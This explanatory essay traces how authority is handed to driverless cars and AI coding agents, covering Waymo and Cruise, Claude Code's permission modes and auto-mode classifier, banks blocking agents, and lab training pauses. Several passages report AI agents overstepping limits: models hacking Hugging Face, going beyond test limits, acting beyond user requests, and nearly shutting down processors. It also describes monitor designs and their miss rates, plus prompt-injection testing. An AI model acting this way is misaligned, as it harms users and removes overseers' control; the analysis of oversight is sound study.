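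The three penalties come to about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02 per cent of what GM had spent on the business. They could hardly have affected its calculations. Losing permission to operate mattered far more, because it stopped Cruise from earning money while its costs continued.

The crash exposed a technical fault, but Cruise had let its cars drive themselves despite earlier signs that they were not ready. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed slightly less often per mile than human-driven Ubers, while Cruise's crashed more than four times as often as Waymo's. The comparison covers only about 1 million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, and it counts many minor crashes, but Cruise was expanding with a system that appeared to be worse than human drivers. GM had told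 investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Waymo was competing for the same passengers. Incentives and competition explain the expansion better than the cars' capability does.

The same regulators let Waymo keep its permits. Its cars performed better, and officials had no comparable reason to distrust what the company told them. GM might also have fixed Cruise's software if it had been willing to pay for several more years of work, as Alphabet was.

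### Recalls

Waymo has corrected faults in its software without reducing the software's authority to drive. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars because the software could drive them into gates and chains. In December it recalled 3,067 because they could pass stopped school buses illegally. Both recalls were software updates, and the cars kept operating without drivers.

The Austin school district recorded about 20 school bus violations by Waymo's cars and asked the company to stop operating during the hours when children get on and off buses. Waymo refused. Liberal.gr reports that two federal agencies investigated the cars' behaviour near school buses, and that San Francisco officials worry about stalled cars that police or firefighters have to move. The city pays for that help, so Waymo doesn't bear the full cost of its software's mistakes.

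### Cities and states that said no

By 2025 Waymo had a strong safety record in several cities, but other cities still would not let it operate without a driver. New York City let it test its cars that year with an employee at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless taxi services elsewhere in New York State. Taxi drivers' groups objected, and she withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

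In Boston, where Waymo had been mapping the streets, city councillors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every driverless car and to study the effect on jobs. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, supported the requirement. Waymo also planned to carry passengers in Washington, D.C., in 2026, but early that year the city had not passed a law letting the company operate without a human operator in the car.

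The technology was much the same on both sides of these borders, so it cannot explain most of the difference. Local conditions explain some of it, since Boston has heavy snow and confusing streets, and good results in Phoenix do not guarantee good results there. But officials could have dealt with that doubt by setting a test for Waymo to pass. Permanently requiring a human operator would protect a job even after the car had passed such a test.

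Elected officials may face more pressure to restrict driverless cars than to allow them. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. If the same difference held in New York, a fleet driving 20 million miles a year would prevent about 62 injury crashes. Nobody can identify the people the fleet would spare, so none of them will lobby for it. More than 100,000 people hold licences to drive the city's taxis and other hired cars, and they know that their income is at risk.

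## AI coding agents and the approval of their actions

A programmer can let an AI coding agent work unsupervised by changing a setting, whereas Waymo needed state permits before its cars could carry paying passengers in California without a driver. Claude Code is the best-documented agent because Anthropic, the AI company that sells it, publishes data on how people use it, so most of the evidence comes from the seller.

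A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, change them and run commands. If a developer asks one to fix a website's login page, the agent might find and edit the relevant files, run the site's tests and try again when one fails. It may also install other people's code, delete files or send data over the internet.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes the code an agent produces from the actions it takes while producing it. A developer who reviews an agent's new login code cannot tell from the code whether the agent deleted a customer database while testing it.

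### What a permission prompt asks

A permission prompt shows the user an action the agent proposes and waits for a yes or no. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists several settings for Claude Code, four of which are most relevant here.

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands |
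| Auto | Almost anything, unless a second model blocks it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything, with no second model checking |

An approval prompt can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". The first part of the command runs whatever instructions the project lists under "clean". Those instructions might delete temporary files in one project and irreplaceable data in another, and the prompt would look the same in both.

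### How much freedom users gave Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people gave Claude Code more freedom as they used it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible because interrupting is the main way to stop an agent that no longer waits for approval. But experienced users may also have set harder tasks that needed more correction, and 17 per cent of interruptions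 happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The longest turns also got longer. In autumn 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

Users who approve every command still leave most choices about how to do the work to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to an average of about ten actions. In Manual mode, users had formal authority over most of those actions, but the agent usually decided what the options were.

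### Whether the models could have handled more

Anthropic found that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump each time it released a better model. It inferred that model capability was not the only cause of the growth, and that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar claims. All three companies benefit if customers believe these claims.

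The smooth growth in turn length is weak evidence for this. People take time to try a new model and learn what it does well, so a sudden improvement in capability could change their behaviour gradually. Anthropic was also improving the rest of the product daily. Turn length depends partly on the model's training as well as on users' trust, because Anthropic trains the agent to stop and ask questions, which ends the turn.

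The users and their work were changing too. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suggests that newcomers changed the average, and that people returning from the holidays moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, similar changes could explain some of the earlier increase in turn length. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27 per cent.

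METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic also compared the longest turns with this estimate, but acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR measured how long tasks would take a person, while a turn's length is how long the agent works, so an agent that finished a five-hour task in 40 minutes would record a 40-minute turn. The model also succeeded at tasks of that length only half the time, so a developer might reasonably refuse to let it do them unsupervised.

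Anthropic's internal data are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But people delegated more as the agent improved, as we would expect if capability determines delegation. The difference between new and experienced users is better evidence that capability is not the only factor, because both groups could use the same models. Even so, people who complete 750 sessions probably got good results from the agent from the start, and new users began with a setting that required manual approval.

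### How attention wears off

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97 per cent. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. They were evidently willing to object to some things, although people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without thinking it dangerous.

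Outside researchers found a similar pattern when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The study was observational, so better code may explain some of the change.

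*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, and not because they trust it more. Software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore treat a tired user's clicks as a preference. Some participants also described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within the folders they had been given access to. Permission rules based on location would not prevent this.

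Asking a person to approve fewer actions can therefore make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that safety is greatest when software refers only some actions to a person. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous. A developer who has to approve all 200 may stop reading and catch only one dangerous action. If she has to approve only the 20 that software flags as most suspicious, and eight of those are dangerous, she might catch four.

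### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode in which a second AI model, acting as a classifier, makes most approval decisions. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no approval. For riskier actions, such as running a command, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it checks it again with more reasoning. If it confirms the block, the agent has to look for another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

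The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a bad argument from the agent cannot influence its decision. It is supposed to check whether the user authorised each specific action. For example, if a user asks the agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

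In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17 per cent of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic said auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who checked every action carefully.

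### The change of default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Users could still choose Manual mode, and the change did not override defaults set by team administrators. Anthropic also announced that these customers would no longer pay for the computing the classifier used (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). On October 22, the company said auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. Newer versions of Claude Code now start in auto mode on business plans too.

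Before the change, the agent stopped if the user ignored an approval prompt. Under the new default, it continues unless the classifier blocks it or the user interrupts. For people who had used Manual mode only because it was the default, the change moved authority from them to the software without their choosing it.

For other users, auto mode somewhat reduced the agent's freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had used that mode or told the software to stop asking about commands. Auto mode also ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run any code. The company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were making its engineers more likely to skip checks altogether.

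### How strong Anthropic's evidence is

Anthropic supported the new default with several results, all from tests that it ran or commissioned or from its own usage data.

| Result | How Anthropic obtained it |
|---|---|
| People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89% | Controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers |
| Serious harm that users had not requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode | Comparison of sessions in which users had chosen their own mode |
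| Users who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more code changes | Usage data from business customers who had chosen to adopt it |
| No attack succeeded in 720 attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode | Tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs |

The experiment with paid testers is the most informative. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that they had blocked. Because both judged the same commands, differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

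However, the testers were working in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose. A developer working on her company's live database would probably be more careful. A classifier that blocked every command would also have caught 100 per cent of the dangerous ones, so the result needs to be read alongside the share of harmless commands blocked. Anthropic's figure of 0.4 per cent comes from March, before it changed the classifier.

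The comparison of flagged sessions is much weaker. People who chose auto mode may have had different projects or habits, and the sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious the harm was. The 25 per cent increase in code changes has the same selection problem, because enthusiastic or productive teams may have adopted auto mode first. The figure also doesn't measure whether the extra changes were useful.

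Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The test shows little about auto mode, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models without it. Another outside firm, Apollo Research, found weaknesses that Anthropic then tried to fix, and the classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

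Anthropic sells access to these models and says auto mode makes it more practical to leave them running for hours. It therefore gains if customers stop approving each action, whether or not doing so is safer. In a separate post about outside research, Anthropic acknowledged that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions.

Independent evidence on automatic approval is more mixed. *Shall We Approve?* found that models judging only a command's text blocked dangerous commands and harmless versions of them alike. Letting the models predict a command's effects reduced harm but not mistaken blocking, while showing them its observed effects reduced both. Anthropic has moved a little in this direction by giving its classifier information on whether a project contains unsaved work before a command that could discard it. The comparison between 13.6 and 89 per cent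 still comes from one experiment, which Anthropic paid for.

If those figures hold in ordinary work, a firm might prefer the classifier even if it bore the full cost of every error. Suppose a developer costs $60 an hour and answers 100 prompts a day, spending ten seconds on each, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The time she spends on approvals costs about $17 a day. If she catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, she stops one about every 74 working days, which works out at about $1,200 for each command stopped. The classifier would stop one about every 11 working days at very little cost. Anthropic made the same choice for its own engineers, and reports that the classifier stopped an agent from shutting down hundreds of the company's processors during training runs.

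### Banks and their customers' agents

In October 2026, several large American banks blocked outside AI agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. Some customers had given agents their usernames and passwords. Some agents seemed to attempt things their users had not asked for, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which draws on reports from Axios and Reuters. The article adds that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money this way. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though it said it had seen no rogue ones on its systems.

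The banks mostly still let agents view account information. Citi lets approved services read it but not move money. The brokerage Charles Schwab plans connections that would let agents check balances and do research. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab was blocking attempts by major agents "in the 'tens and twenties' each week", a small number for such a large firm.

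Liability explains much of why organisations limit what AI agents can do without approval. If an agent misunderstands an instruction and sends $5,000 to the wrong person, the customer, the bank and the agent's maker could each blame the others. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America will keep its limits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and that it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

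Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* notes that agents could automatically move idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. A customer who moved $10,000 from an account paying nothing to one paying 4 per cent would gain $400 a year, and her bank would lose a cheap source of funds. An agent that never made a mistake would threaten this income more than an unreliable one. If banks continue to block agents' payments after settling who is liable, protecting deposits will become a more likely explanation than liability.

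### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also withdrew authority from their own agents. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training and testing that summer, after its models went beyond the limits of their tests.

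These agents had shown that they could do things their developers had not meant to allow, so their growing ability was a reason to give them less authority. The capability explanation works best if capability includes staying within limits. Developers can measure how often an agent finishes a task much more easily than how often it will break a rule in an untested situation.

Pausing put companies at some disadvantage, because rivals could keep working. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would only change which one leads. Anthropic has instead proposed a system that would let several AI companies in different countries slow down together and check that the others had done so.

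### How much of Anthropic's research Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AL4 covered 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3, where AI collaborates with people, or above, and none was at AL5.

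Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its data.

A small change in practice can also raise the index quickly. If a researcher used to give Claude three instructions for a typical task and now gives it one, her work might move from AL3 to AL4 although Claude does only slightly more of it. The index measures who does the work, which is not quite the same as who has decision authority, since a person who supervises an AL4 task may still reject the result.

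Much of that supervision is now automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards and referred about 50 cases a week to people, who therefore examined roughly one case for every 4.5 million decisions.

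### Capability, rivalry or the cost of review

Better models probably explain most of the timing. Anthropic already had rivals and expensive engineers in February, when Claude led almost none of its research, so neither competition nor wages easily explains the change by August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes rapid progress in the abilities this work requires. Scores on a test of AI's ability to reproduce published research results rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

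The time that review takes helps to explain why people stopped checking individual steps. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's work. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours writing code and a colleague spends two hours reviewing it. If an agent cuts the writing to 48 minutes, review rises from 20 per cent of the total time to over 70 per cent. The company would then gain much more by shortening the review than by speeding up the writing further. This pressure arises only once an agent can write the code, so it helps more to explain how Anthropic supervises Claude than why Claude began to lead.

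Rivalry affects how quickly a company gives agents more authority. In autumn 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all promoting agents that carry out longer tasks in the background, according to the Romanian news site HotNews. A company that kept people approving every step would risk falling behind in products and research. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if AI companies coordinated the pace of development, which implies that the numbers do not depend on Claude's abilities alone.

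Anthropic has encouraged other AI companies to publish similar measurements. If a company had equally capable models and a similar review burden but let the models lead much less of its research, that would be good evidence that managers still have a real choice about how much to delegate.
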